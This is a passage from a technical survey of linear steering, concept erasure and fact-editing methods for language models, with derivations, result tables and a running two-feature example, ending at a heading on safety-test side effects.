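Dual steering, as Park and colleagues call their method for the final layer, extends this to pushes of any size. Suppose a probe β determines the concept's probability exactly, through a logistic function of βᵀh. Among all activations with a given probe score, the one whose predictions are closest to the original satisfies

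E[γ | new h] = E[γ | old h] + tβ

for some number t. The average token vector moves in a straight line along the probe, while the activation itself may follow a curve. Their regularised update, (Cov(γ) + αI)v = β, approximates this path in small steps.

An invented example shows how this differs from adding the probe. After "He is my", a model assigns probabilities of 79% to "father", 1% to "mother" and 20% to "friend". Their token vectors are (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the gender probe points along (1, 0). The aim is to make "father" and "mother" equally likely.

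| | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 79% | 1% | 20% |
| Adding the probe | 23.5% | 23.5% | 53% |
| Dual steering | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Adding the probe lowers the score of "father" and raises that of "mother" but leaves the score of "friend" unchanged. The probability of "friend" therefore rises while neither gendered word has a high score. Dual steering keeps the second entry of the average token vector constant. In this example that entry is exactly the probability of "friend", so dual steering must also lower the score of "friend", and the total push is (2.18, −1.50) instead of (2.18, 0).

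The guarantee that dual steering disturbs other features as little as possible also needs every pair of words to split its probability in the same proportion, which Park and colleagues call concept factorisation. A model that splits "father" and "mother" 9 to 1 but "uncle" and "aunt" 6 to 4 violates this. If the condition holds, the divergence separates into two parts:

total KL = π × (KL of the concept) + (KL of everything else),

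where π is the probability that the unsteered model gives to all the paired words. Fixing the probe score fixes the concept's probability, so only the second part can still vary, and minimising the total minimises it.

Park and colleagues tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B, with three changes of verb form and a change from English to French, and on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with captions. They used mean differences as probes and compared dual steering with adding the same vector, at equal concept probability. Dual steering generally did better on the total probability of the paired words, the KL divergence of everything else, and the ranking of unrelated outputs. In one image test that steered from cat to dog, adding the vector made a picture of both animals the top match partway through, while dual steering moved the probability directly from cat pictures to the corresponding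 dog pictures.

The advantage was smaller when the vector was the mean difference of the activations themselves. Adding this vector often kept the total probability of the paired words steady and disturbed unrelated outputs little, although their ranking could still shift. This agrees with the view of the mean difference as a displacement, which a researcher can add without converting it first. The probes also violated the theorem's first assumption. At a given probe score, dual-steered activations usually had a lower concept probability than natural ones, so the score didn't completely determine the concept.

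### The causal inner product

Before dual steering, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, used a related matrix that stays the same for every prompt. They wanted angles that reflect meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if either can change without the other, as gender and language can. Their poster, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, defines the causal inner product as one that makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular.

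The model's predictions alone can't determine this inner product. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, we can replace every token vector γ by A(γ − γ₀) and every final activation h by A⁻ᵀh, for any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector γ₀. The token scores then change only by a constant shared by all tokens, which the softmax cancels. But the angles between the vectors change, so choosing A requires some further principle.

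Park, Choe and Veitch estimate the inner product from the covariance of all the token vectors γ in the vocabulary, weighting each equally. To change a concept whose readout is r, such as the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king", they add Cov(γ)⁻¹r, which is the cost-matrix rule again. Dual steering uses the same formula but weights each token by its current probability, so the matrix changes with the prompt. Park, Choe and Veitch's matrix is fixed, so it counts a change to a very unlikely token as heavily as a change to the most likely one.

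The two methods also had different tests of success. The earlier work measured differences between token scores, for example whether a gender vector changed the difference between "king" and "queen" but not the one between "king" and "King". Park and colleagues object that such differences can stay constant while the probabilities change a great deal, because other tokens gain or lose probability too. The "friend" example shows this on a small scale.

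Perpendicular directions are weak evidence for the causal inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the perpendicularity found in this line of work appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. One likely reason is that whitening equalises the variance of the token vectors in all directions, and in thousands of dimensions most unrelated vectors are then nearly perpendicular whatever they mean.

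### Carrying the cost back to earlier layers

Dual steering works only on the activation that feeds the softmax, whereas researchers usually steer near the middle of a model. Wang and colleagues bridge the gap with the Jacobian J, the matrix that describes how a small change at the chosen layer changes the final activation. A push δ becomes approximately Jδ at the last layer, so its cost is

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀCov(γ)J.

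The final-layer probe β becomes the readout r = Jᵀβ at the earlier layer, and the steering direction is (G + αI)⁻¹r. The method recomputes this direction as the activation moves. Computing G exactly is feasible in GPT-2 Small but not in models with 8 billion parameters. For those models, approximating it takes a few hundred partial runs of the model for each case.

They tested three verb endings and compared methods at the same concept probability. The table shows the median number of times more each alternative disturbed unrelated tokens than their method did. The share of cases in which their method did better is in brackets. The results for the two larger models leave out the deepest layer tested.

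| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| Inference-time intervention | 2.01 (80%) | 3.08 (78%) | 3.61 (88%) |
| Same readout, M = identity | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |

The last row is the most informative because it changes only the cost matrix. Unlike the correlation in the COAST paper, it compares directions at an equal effect on the target. In this comparison, weighting pushes by their effect on the output reduced the disturbance, usually by a moderate factor. The method still did worse than the mean difference, which contrastive activation addition uses, in about three cases out of ten.

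These tests suit the method unusually well because a verb ending appears in the next token, and the disturbance that Wang and colleagues measured is nearly the quantity they minimised. Changes in formality or honesty may show only over several sentences, so a matrix built from one next-token prediction can miss them.

### In-distribution steering and conceptors

The covariance can also be used to limit the steering strength without changing the direction. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, steer along the mean difference v, using the largest strength α that keeps h + αv within a set Mahalanobis distance of the target class. They set this limit so that 95% of the class's own examples fall within it. The squared distance is quadratic in α, so they can solve for the strength at every token. If no α brings h + αv within the limit, they use the α that brings it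 closest to the class.

On three sets of open-ended questions and six models, this method corrected more unwanted answers on average than contrastive activation addition at two fixed strengths. Its text was slightly less predictable than at the weaker fixed strength. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, average perplexity was 5.73 against 5.15. Part of the gain may come from stronger steering, since the average strength in Gemma-2-2B was 1.5 to 4 times the weaker fixed strength. Vogels and colleagues measure distance only within the main axes of variation, which together account for 40% of the variance. This avoids unstable estimates but ignores the low-variance directions, where a push is most unusual.

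Conceptors use a matrix in place of a steering vector. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, collect activations from prompts that demonstrate a task, compute R, the average of hhᵀ, and multiply each new activation by

C = R(R + ηI)⁻¹,

and then by a constant. (They write η as 1/α², where α is called the aperture.) Along an axis where R has eigenvalue s, the matrix keeps the fraction s/(s + η). With their usual setting, η = 100, an axis with s = 10,000 keeps 99% of its component and one with s = 1 keeps about 1%.

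This matrix is a Wiener filter, as *A conceptor by any other name* points out. Suppose we observe x = s + n, where the signal s has second moment R and the noise n is uncorrelated with it and has variance η in every direction. The matrix that minimises E‖s − Cx‖² satisfies C E[xxᵀ] = E[sxᵀ]. Since E[xxᵀ] = R + ηI and E[sxᵀ] = R, the solution is the conceptor. If the noise has some other covariance N, the filter becomes R(R + N)⁻¹. Using a conceptor therefore means treating everything the examples don't contain as noise that is equally strong in every direction.

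Postmus and Abreu found that models did tasks such as giving antonyms or capital cities better when steered with a conceptor than with an added vector. In GPT-J, accuracy on antonyms was 21% with the vector and 52% with the conceptor. The vector was the average activation on the task prompts, and subtracting a general average from it raised accuracy to 31%. But a conceptor isn't designed to limit side effects. It reduces every component of the activation that is weak in the examples, including features that other behaviours need. Postmus and Abreu leave its effect on general capabilities to later research.

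*A conceptor by any other name* proposes a gentler use, in which the conceptor selects which part of one activation to replace with the corresponding part of another. For example, a conceptor for persona could transfer a pirate's manner without changing the topic or language. The post includes no experiments.

### Choosing a cost matrix

The choice of M depends on what the developer wants to keep the same. For the model's predictions on ordinary text, the most direct choice is the average of G over a sample of such text. For small pushes, half of δᵀMδ is then the average KL divergence on that sample, which Sadeghi and Becker held fixed in their sweep. This gives a single vector that the developer can compute once and reuse, whereas Wang and colleagues solve for a new direction at each activation.

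We can estimate the average from sampled gradients. G equals the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to h of the log-probability of a token drawn from the model's own predictions. Each backward pass through the later layers gives one sample of g. If there are fewer samples than coordinates, M needs diagonal loading, just as a covariance does.

The sample should match the intended use. A coding assistant needs a matrix computed from code, because one computed from encyclopaedia articles would do little to protect its programming ability. For behaviours that unfold over many tokens, the KL divergence should cover predictions of later tokens as well as the next one, which takes more computation.

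If backward passes take too much compute, or the main worry is that steering will produce incoherent text, M = Σ⁻¹ is a reasonable alternative. With a whitened probe from the same texts, the resulting direction is the mean difference, so there is no matrix to invert. Developers can then set the steering strength by limiting the Mahalanobis distance. This choice allows leakage into correlated features, so a developer who wants to protect a particular feature still needs balanced texts or a constraint.

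Choosing M = Σ needs the most justification, because without heavy loading it gives the strongly whitened directions that often steered poorly in Sadeghi and Becker's sweep.

These matrices can also be combined. Adding κrⱼrⱼᵀ to M for each named feature, with a large κ, protects those features almost as strictly as a constraint would, while the rest of M limits side effects on unnamed features. The target readout should be chosen as carefully as M. Where possible, it should be the gradient, averaged over many prompts, of a measure of the behaviour the developer wants to change, such as the log-probability of a correct answer minus that of a wrong one.

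Steering fewer tokens can reduce side effects under any cost matrix. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, applied COAST and plain addition only to a short span of tokens starting with the last prompt token. Across four models and five tasks, steering a single token often kept much of the intended effect and preserved more of the model's general ability than steering every token.

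## Erasing a concept

Steering changes how strongly a concept appears in an activation, while erasure aims to leave later layers with no access to the concept. For example, a company that ranks job applicants with a language model may want to erase gender from the activations. Researchers also erase a concept to test whether a model relies on it. Erasure needs both a filter, which measures how much of the concept an activation contains, and a pattern, which is the direction to subtract.

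### What a linear probe can use

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines a concept as linearly guarded if, under every convex loss, no linear probe predicts its label better than a constant guess does. A constant guess ignores the activation. If 60% of the texts are true, for instance, it gives every text a 60% chance of being true.

A concept is linearly guarded exactly when its label has zero covariance with every coordinate of the activation. For a concept with two classes, this means both classes have the same average activation.

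Equal averages are sufficient by the averaging argument in Belrose's steering theorem. To see why they are also necessary, start a logistic probe at the best constant guess, with w = 0 and labels of 0 and 1. The gradient of its expected loss is then

−Cov(h, y).

If the covariance isn't zero, a small step along it makes the probe better than the constant.

An affine eraser replaces h with Ph + b, where P is a matrix and b a fixed vector. The covariance with the label becomes P Cov(h, y), so P has to send the mean difference Δμ to zero. Any P that does this is a valid eraser, however it acts on other directions.

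### Removing the probe weights

The most obvious way to hide a concept from a probe is to project the probe's weights out of the activations. If φ is the angle between those weights and Δμ, a mean difference of length ‖Δμ‖ sin φ remains, and a new probe can use it. This is why the fifth of the earlier predictions was that erasing probe weights would leave information behind.

*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* tested erasure by projecting out each candidate direction and training a new classifier on separate texts. Removing the logistic-regression weights had no visible effect on the new classifier's accuracy. Removing the mean difference worked about as well as LEACE, the best linear eraser in the comparison.

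Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a probe, projects out its weights, and repeats this on the result until new probes fail, which can take many rounds. Belrose and colleagues used INLP to remove part-of-speech information, with 18 categories, from the activations of BERT, an older language model. INLP deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions in 20 rounds, compared with 17 for LEACE, and even after INLP a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common category.

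*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a signal of whether a model's answer is correct. After 32 rounds of INLP, probes still detected the signal with an AUC of 0.58 to 0.75 in five models. Projecting out a single direction found by RLACE, a method that trains the projection against an adversarial probe, brought the AUC to about 0.50 in all five. This direction differed from the one INLP's first probe found.

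Projecting out Δμ, known as mean projection, makes the class averages equal in one step. This equality is guaranteed only for the texts used to compute Δμ, because a new sample has a slightly different mean difference. In the utility experiment, a classifier's accuracy fell to chance when it was trained on the same texts as the eraser, but stayed above chance when it was trained on other texts.

Shrinking activations along a direction isn't enough to erase a concept. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) multiplies activations by I − C, where C is a conceptor matrix as described earlier. This makes some components much smaller but never exactly zero, so a new probe can compensate with larger weights. Across three models and seven concepts, new probes had an average AUC of 0.928 both before and after the multiplication.

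### Reading with one direction and subtracting along another

Mean projection erases the concept but changes the activation more than necessary. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest change that still erases the concept. For one binary concept, the LEACE formula follows from a short argument about covariances.

Assume that the activations are centred, and let m = Cov(h, y). Any linear function uᵀh of the activation has covariance uᵀm with the label. Now consider the score of the whitened probe, s = mᵀΣ_h⁻¹h. Its covariance with uᵀh is

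uᵀΣ_hΣ_h⁻¹m = uᵀm,

which is the same number. A linear function of the activation is therefore uncorrelated with the label exactly when it is uncorrelated with s. To erase the concept with the smallest mean squared change, we can regress each coordinate on s and subtract the fitted part. Coordinate i has covariance mᵢ with s, and s has variance mᵀΣ_h⁻¹m, so the eraser is

r(h) = h − m (mᵀΣ_h⁻¹h) / (mᵀΣ_h⁻¹m).

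The fraction mᵀΣ_h⁻¹h / mᵀΣ_h⁻¹m is Capon's beamformer with the mean difference m as its pattern. LEACE measures the concept with this whitened filter and subtracts the result along m. Belrose and colleagues describe the same operation as whitening the activations, projecting out one direction and undoing the whitening. The connection to Capon comes from comparing the two formulas and isn't in their paper.

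LEACE also provably minimises the average of δᵀMδ among all affine erasers, where δ is the change to the activation, for every cost matrix M at once. Regression gives the best approximation to each coordinate separately, whichever axes we choose, so the solution doesn't depend on how M weights the coordinates. Choosing M, the hard part of steering, is therefore unnecessary for erasure.

If a later layer computes a readout rᵀh, LEACE changes its value by the smallest mean squared amount that any affine eraser can achieve, though this change may still be large.

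### The two-feature example

In the running example, truthfulness and formality have a label correlation of 0.5 and patterns 53 degrees apart. The table shows the effect of erasing truthfulness. The covariance columns give the length of the covariance vector between the activation and each label.

| Operation | Truthfulness covariance | Formality covariance | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
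| None | 1.36 | 1.36 | 0 |
| Project out the whitened direction | 0.96 | 1.22 | 1.05 |
| Project out a second probe as well | 0 | 0 | 2.80 |
| Project out the mean difference | 0 | 0.44 | 2.44 |
| LEACE | 0 | 0.62 | 2.09 |

Projecting out the best probe direction leaves 70% of the truthfulness covariance. A second round of INLP removes the rest by deleting the only remaining dimension, which also erases formality. Real activations have many more dimensions, but each extra round still removes some of the signal for other features.

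LEACE does less damage than mean projection but still cuts the covariance with formality by more than half. Afterwards all the activations lie on one line, and the position of a text on that line is proportional to

y₂ − 0.5y₁ + noise.

Erasing truthfulness also removes the part of formality that truthfulness predicts. Average formality falls from 1 to 0.5 for true formal texts and rises from −1 to −0.5 for false casual ones. With a threshold at zero, the best formality probe misclassifies 13% of texts, up from 0.3% before the erasure.

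Most of this damage comes from the correlation between the labels. If the labels were balanced and the patterns stayed the same, LEACE would leave 95% of the formality covariance and mean projection would leave 80%.

The example also shows that the guarantee is limited. False formal texts average 1.5 on the line and true casual ones −1.5, so among formal texts the false ones score higher than the true ones. Anyone who knows which texts are formal can still detect truthfulness. Even without that knowledge, the rule "positive means true" is right for 62% of texts. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers convex losses such as cross-entropy but not accuracy. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy would output a constant. A nonlinear probe, which can treat the two ends of the line differently from the middle, would be right for about 73% of texts.

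### Erasure in language models

A classifier's error rates can still differ between groups after erasure makes their average activations equal. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's final activations for short biographies and measured how well a classifier still identified each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Re-fitting the classifier after erasure raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap grew again, to 0.158.

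In a harsher experiment, the researchers removed part-of-speech information at every layer. Erasure at one layer changes the activations at the next, so they fitted the erasers in order, each on activations that the previous ones had altered. They compared LEACE with removing random directions and with spectral attribute removal (SAL), the orthogonal projection that reduces to mean projection for a binary concept. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

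| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

A predictor that ignores context and uses only word frequencies has a loss of 2.90 on the LLaMA data and 2.66 on the Pythia data. SAL raised the loss of all four models above these values, and LEACE did the same for Pythia-12B. Belrose and colleagues conclude that SAL alone would have led them to overestimate how much the models rely on parts of speech. LEACE may also lead to an overestimate, though a smaller one, because it removes whatever is linearly predictable from the part of speech, including aspects of meaning and word order.

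Random directions are a useful control, but they don't test for this kind of damage because they rarely overlap with correlated features. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a stricter random control that removes as much energy as the real erasure. It also measures whether erasing negation, sentiment or entailment from BERT affects the tasks that should depend on each concept and spares the others. The erasures passed 8 of these 11 checks.

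### When the concept predicts the task

The biography result looks reassuring partly because gender only weakly predicts most of the 28 professions. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) tested a stronger correlation in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. They selected biographies so that gender matched the label "professor" or "not professor" 90% of the time, then erased gender. LEACE kept 7% of the squared covariance between the activations and the profession, and mean projection kept 0.1%.

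Their own method, SPLICE, requires P to leave the profession covariance unchanged as well as send the gender covariance to zero. Among the matrices that do both, it picks the one that changes the activations least.

The test used Llama models to complete sentences such as "The plumber wanted that". Each profession had a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The aim was to remove the stereotype and keep the factual information. The first number in each cell is the factor by which a one-unit rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she". The second is the same factor for the factual score. A value of 1 means the score had no influence.

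| Model | No erasure | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.59 / 15.71 | 0.80 / 5.90 | 0.85 / 12.14 | 0.79 / 24.27 |
| Llama-2-13B | 3.84 / 20.2 | 0.84 / 4.81 | 0.88 / 16.32 | 0.81 / 33.24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.98 / 19.02 | 0.87 / 3.50 | 0.88 / 7.68 | 0.82 / 13.43 |

All three methods removed the influence of the stereotype and slightly overshot. LEACE kept more factual information than SAL in every model, as its guarantee would suggest. SPLICE kept the most, but in the two Llama-2 models it made the factual score much more influential than before, so it didn't strictly preserve that information.

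In the two-feature example, SPLICE keeps the formality covariance at 1.36 but raises the mean squared change to 3.42, which is more than the 2.80 from replacing every activation with the average. SPLICE has to stretch what remains of formality to restore its original covariance, and this also amplifies the noise. Holstege and colleagues likewise warn that SPLICE can distort activations, and it sometimes failed when they applied it to middle layers.

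Stretching also doesn't create information. They prove that a new linear classifier trained without a penalty on its weights makes the same predictions after any eraser that removes the same direction. In the example, a new formality probe would misclassify 13% of texts after LEACE, SPLICE or mean projection. The choice among them matters when the later layers stay fixed, as they do in a language model.

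### A conflict between two kinds of erasure

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, show that no linear eraser can avoid this problem. Suppose a hospital shares image activations so that others can diagnose a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. The covariance between the activations and the tube label has two parts:

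total covariance = covariance within each diagnosis + a part due to the diagnosis.

The second part is proportional to the product of the association between tube and diagnosis and the difference in average activation between diagnoses. LEACE makes the total zero. If the activations still contain a linear signal for the diagnosis, the second part isn't zero, so the first part must cancel it. The tube then remains detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. In the running example, the same cancellation makes false formal texts score higher than true formal ones.

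Erasure mainly harms comparisons between patients who fit the association, such as a sick patient with a tube and a healthy one without. Let β be the difference in how common the diagnosis is with and without a tube. In a simplified version of their model, erasure multiplies the gap in score between those two patients by 1 − β. It multiplies the gap between a sick patient without a tube and a healthy one with a tube by 1 + β, but such pairs are rarer.

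In chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, β was about 0.77. Erasing the tube concept with LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear probe for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731, and 73% of the loss came from comparisons between patients with and without tubes. A logistic attacker given the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.606.

He and colleagues propose erasing the covariance within each diagnosis instead. Their method, TC-LEACE, brought the diagnostic AUROC back up to 0.865. The attacker's AUROC was 0.624, slightly higher than after LEACE. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes in photographs, most only weakly associated, the method's overall advantage over LEACE wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The advantage was concentrated in the most strongly associated pairs.

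In the two-feature example, TC-LEACE would read with Capon's beamformer for the truthfulness pattern a₁ and subtract along a₁, with formality as the permitted task. The formality covariance would fall only from 1.36 to 1.24, with a mean squared change of 1.01. A truthfulness covariance of 0.62 would remain, entirely due to the correlation with formality. This remaining covariance would be acceptable for a researcher who wants to isolate truthfulness, but not for a company that must keep a classifier from using gender even indirectly.

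### What nonlinear probes recover

Linear erasure does little to stop nonlinear probes from detecting a concept. In the photographs that He and colleagues studied, linear probes trained on new images after LEACE had an average AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the image model, while small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so a concept that no linear probe can detect may still influence the output.

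*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the most that an eraser can keep if it has to defeat every possible probe. For activations h that fully determine the concept y, the bound is the conditional entropy

H(h | y) = H(h) − H(y).

For a concept with two equally common values, this bound is one bit less than the original information. An eraser can reach the bound if the two classes have the same distribution up to relabelling, because it can then map both onto the same set of outputs. If the distributions differ, perfect erasure loses more information. The bound also counts every bit equally and doesn't account for whether later layers can read the information that survives.

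Existing methods were far from this bound in the paper's simulations. INLP and LEACE kept most of the information, but nonlinear classifiers could still detect the concept. Two nonlinear methods hid the concept but squeezed the activations into a small region and lost much of the other information.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder whose output is as independent of the concept as possible, and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from that output and the concept label. On BERT activations for biographies, accuracy at predicting gender fell to about 56%, roughly chance, while accuracy at predicting profession stayed at about 74%. At a similar level of erasure, profession accuracy was 56% and 61% for the two versions of the previous best method.

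Their theoretical guarantee assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept. They note that if it isn't, no method can both preserve it perfectly and erase the concept. *MUtE* (2026) still describes general nonlinear erasure as an open challenge.

### From erasing to converting

The decoder can also convert one concept value into another. In the ideal case, encoding a toxic activation and decoding it with the label "non-toxic" changes only its toxicity.

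Singh and colleagues studied the affine version of this in *Representation Surgery* (2024). The smallest edit that gives toxic activations the same average as non-toxic ones, measured by mean squared change, is to add the difference between the two averages to every toxic activation. The mean squared change is then the squared distance between the averages, which is the minimum possible for any edit that matches them. A second version also matches the covariances, which requires stretching and rotating the activations as well as shifting them.

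Simai and colleagues compared these methods in Qwen2.5-7B at strengths that kept the text about equally relevant to the prompt. Toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.095 with the mean alone, 0.078 with the mean and covariance, and 0.074 with the decoder. Perplexity rose from 3.44 to 3.74, 3.94 and 3.81, respectively. Matching more than the mean reduced toxicity further but made the text slightly less fluent.

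### Editing single facts

Fact editing separates reading from writing in the same way, although it changes the model's weights rather than its activations. In each layer, a matrix W multiplies a vector k, called the key, and the model adds the result to the activation. Rank-one model editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats this multiplication as a lookup, in which the key for "Eiffel Tower" retrieves a value that contains facts about the tower, including its city.

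To move the tower to Rome, the new matrix must return a chosen value v* for the tower's key k*. A rank-one edit does this with

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ, where uᵀk* = 1.

For any other key k, the output changes by (v* − Wk*) multiplied by uᵀk. The vector u is therefore a filter that decides which inputs trigger the edit, and v* − Wk* is what the edit writes. If C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, the average disturbance to other keys is proportional to uᵀCu. Minimising this subject to uᵀk* = 1 is Capon's problem again, and the solution is

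u = C⁻¹k* / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

Meng and colleagues derive this as a constrained least-squares problem, without mentioning beamformers. They choose the value v* separately, by gradient descent until the model predicts "Rome", so v* depends on how later layers respond. The filter depends on the statistics of the keys.

Their later method, MEMIT, inserts thousands of facts at once and spreads them over several layers. It no longer requires each new value to be exact. For a single fact in one layer, its filter is proportional to

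(C + k*k*ᵀ)⁻¹k* = C⁻¹k* / (1 + k*ᵀC⁻¹k*),

with C scaled to set the importance of old facts. This has the same direction as ROME's filter but a gain below one, just as the Wiener filter is a turned-down version of Capon's.

AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) replaces the penalty with a constraint. It projects the edit onto directions in which ordinary keys have almost no variance, so the outputs for those keys barely change. This resembles a beamformer that blocks the interference completely.

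Researchers usually measure side effects by testing neighbouring facts, such as the locations of other landmarks in Paris, and counting how often the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than the newly inserted one. This rate fell from 78.1% to 75.4% after single ROME edits in GPT-2-XL, and from 83.5% to 73.7% after 10,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J. In Llama-3-8B, 2,000 edits in successive batches lowered it from 89.5% to 51.6% with MEMIT and to 67.9% with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit's constraint helped considerably but couldn't fully protect neighbouring facts, because their keys resemble the edited one. A filter that responds to the Eiffel Tower therefore tends to respond a little to the Louvre.

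A mismatch between the assumed and actual key can do much more damage. *The Fall of ROME* (Yang et al., 2024) examines cases in which a single ROME edit ruined a model, and traces them to an inconsistency in ROME's code. The code computed the filter from a key averaged over several preceding contexts, but scaled it with the key for the subject alone. When the subject was the first token of the prompt, the two keys were very different. The filter's response to the second key was then tiny, and dividing by it made the edit enormous. Using the averaged key in both places prevented the collapse. Radar engineers have the same problem when a beamformer's assumed array response is wrong.

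Hase and colleagues (2023) found that locating a fact in a model also barely helps predict which layers give successful edits. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they compared the success of edits at different layers with the results of causal tracing, a method that locates facts by restoring corrupted activations one layer at a time.

Editing can also change too little. Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether models updated facts that follow from an edit. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. The editing methods they tested often failed to update these facts. When an edit has implications like this, it should also change some of the correlated features.

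## Measuring side effects and diagnosing failures

A longer push usually increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so a fair comparison of steering directions has to hold one of them fixed. Researchers can match the effect on the target and compare side effects, or match the side effects and compare effects on the target, as Sadeghi and Becker did with KL divergence. For small pushes, both methods rank directions in the same order, because the effect grows in proportion to the push and KL divergence grows with its square. A direction that steers twice as strongly at equal KL therefore causes a quarter of the KL at equal effect. The rankings can differ at higher strengths, and a developer who needs a certain refusal rate should then match that rate, since users will get the model at that setting.

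A ratio of effect to side effect can depend on the size of the push as well as its direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) divides the rise in the target token's probability by the KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts. Halving a small push halves the rise but quarters the KL, so the ratio doubles. Dividing by the square root of the KL would avoid this.

Besides KL divergence and general ability, a researcher should score any named feature that correlates with the target in the training texts or that would cause harm if it changed. The scores should be signed, because the predictions cover the sign of the leakage as well as its size.

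The measures themselves also need testing. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, steered two reasoning models with mean differences for mathematical concepts, then had each model reread its own text without steering. At a high steering strength, the activations had moved 0.21 standard deviations towards the concept, but a language model judge found no more of the concept in the text. Inserting one real sentence about the concept, without naming it, moved the activations by only 0.15 standard deviations, yet the judge detected it. An internal score can therefore rise when the text has hardly changed. Inserting known amounts of real content is a good way to calibrate both measures.

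### A budget for lost ability

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer*, chose steering strengths under an explicit limit on lost ability. The experiments used four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Raj computed each mean difference from one set of examples and chose the layer on a second set by its effect on the behaviour alone. At that layer, Raj then picked the strength with the largest effect that satisfied

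min over benchmarks of (lower confidence bound of the accuracy change) ≥ −ε.

The benchmarks cover academic knowledge, science questions and common sense. ε was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then fixed the layer and strength and tested them on new questions.

Across the 109 different settings that this procedure selected, steering raised the probability of the wanted answer by almost the same amount on new data (0.124) as on the selection data (0.125). The settings met the ability limit less reliably. With a limit of 1 point, the procedure chose no steering in 32 of 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 settings passed both tests on new data. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed, and with 5 points, 43 of 56 passed.

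Some of the failures at the 1-point budget are probably statistical, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering corrects the model's answers on 5% of 1,500 questions and makes them wrong on another 5%. Accuracy stays the same, but the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy is more than a point below zero, so a strict budget requires a large test set.

Settings that stay within the budget can also have side effects that the budget doesn't cover. At the 3-point settings, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10.2 points. The accuracy figure is rough because the test had only 64 problems, and the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 settings.

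### What the controls rule out

In each of the 109 settings, Raj compared the mean difference with 20 directions from each of three controls. The last column gives the share of settings in which the mean difference beat the 97.5th percentile of its controls.

| Direction | Average gain on new data | Settings where the mean difference won |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.124 | |
| Random, equal length | 0.001 | 96% |
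| Mean difference with shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72% |
| Random, equal KL | 0.003 | 84% |

The equal-length control shows that the steering vector's length doesn't explain the effect. In the stricter equal-KL control, Raj measured the KL divergence each steering vector caused in the model's predictions on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours, then scaled random directions until they caused a KL divergence within 10% of that value. This worked for 95% of the attempted directions. If steering changed answers just by disrupting the model, equally disruptive random directions should have produced similar gains, but on average they produced almost none.

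Directions from the shuffled-label control can overlap with the true mean difference Δμ, a weakness that may explain the control's lower figure. Shuffling multiplies each example pair's activation difference Δᵢ by a random sign before averaging. If all the Δᵢ were equal, every shuffled average would be a multiple of Δμ, and rescaling it to full length would restore the true direction or its exact opposite. The cosine between a shuffled direction and Δμ is typically about as large in magnitude as that between a single Δᵢ and Δμ, regardless of the number of examples. Its sign is random, so the gains average out to zero, but individual controls can still steer strongly. Flipping exactly half of the pairs would remove most of this overlap.

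A confounded direction can pass all three controls. In the two-feature example, the mean difference would outperform random and shuffled directions at raising truthfulness even though it contains half the formality pattern. We would detect the problem only by measuring formality.

### Side effects across safety tests

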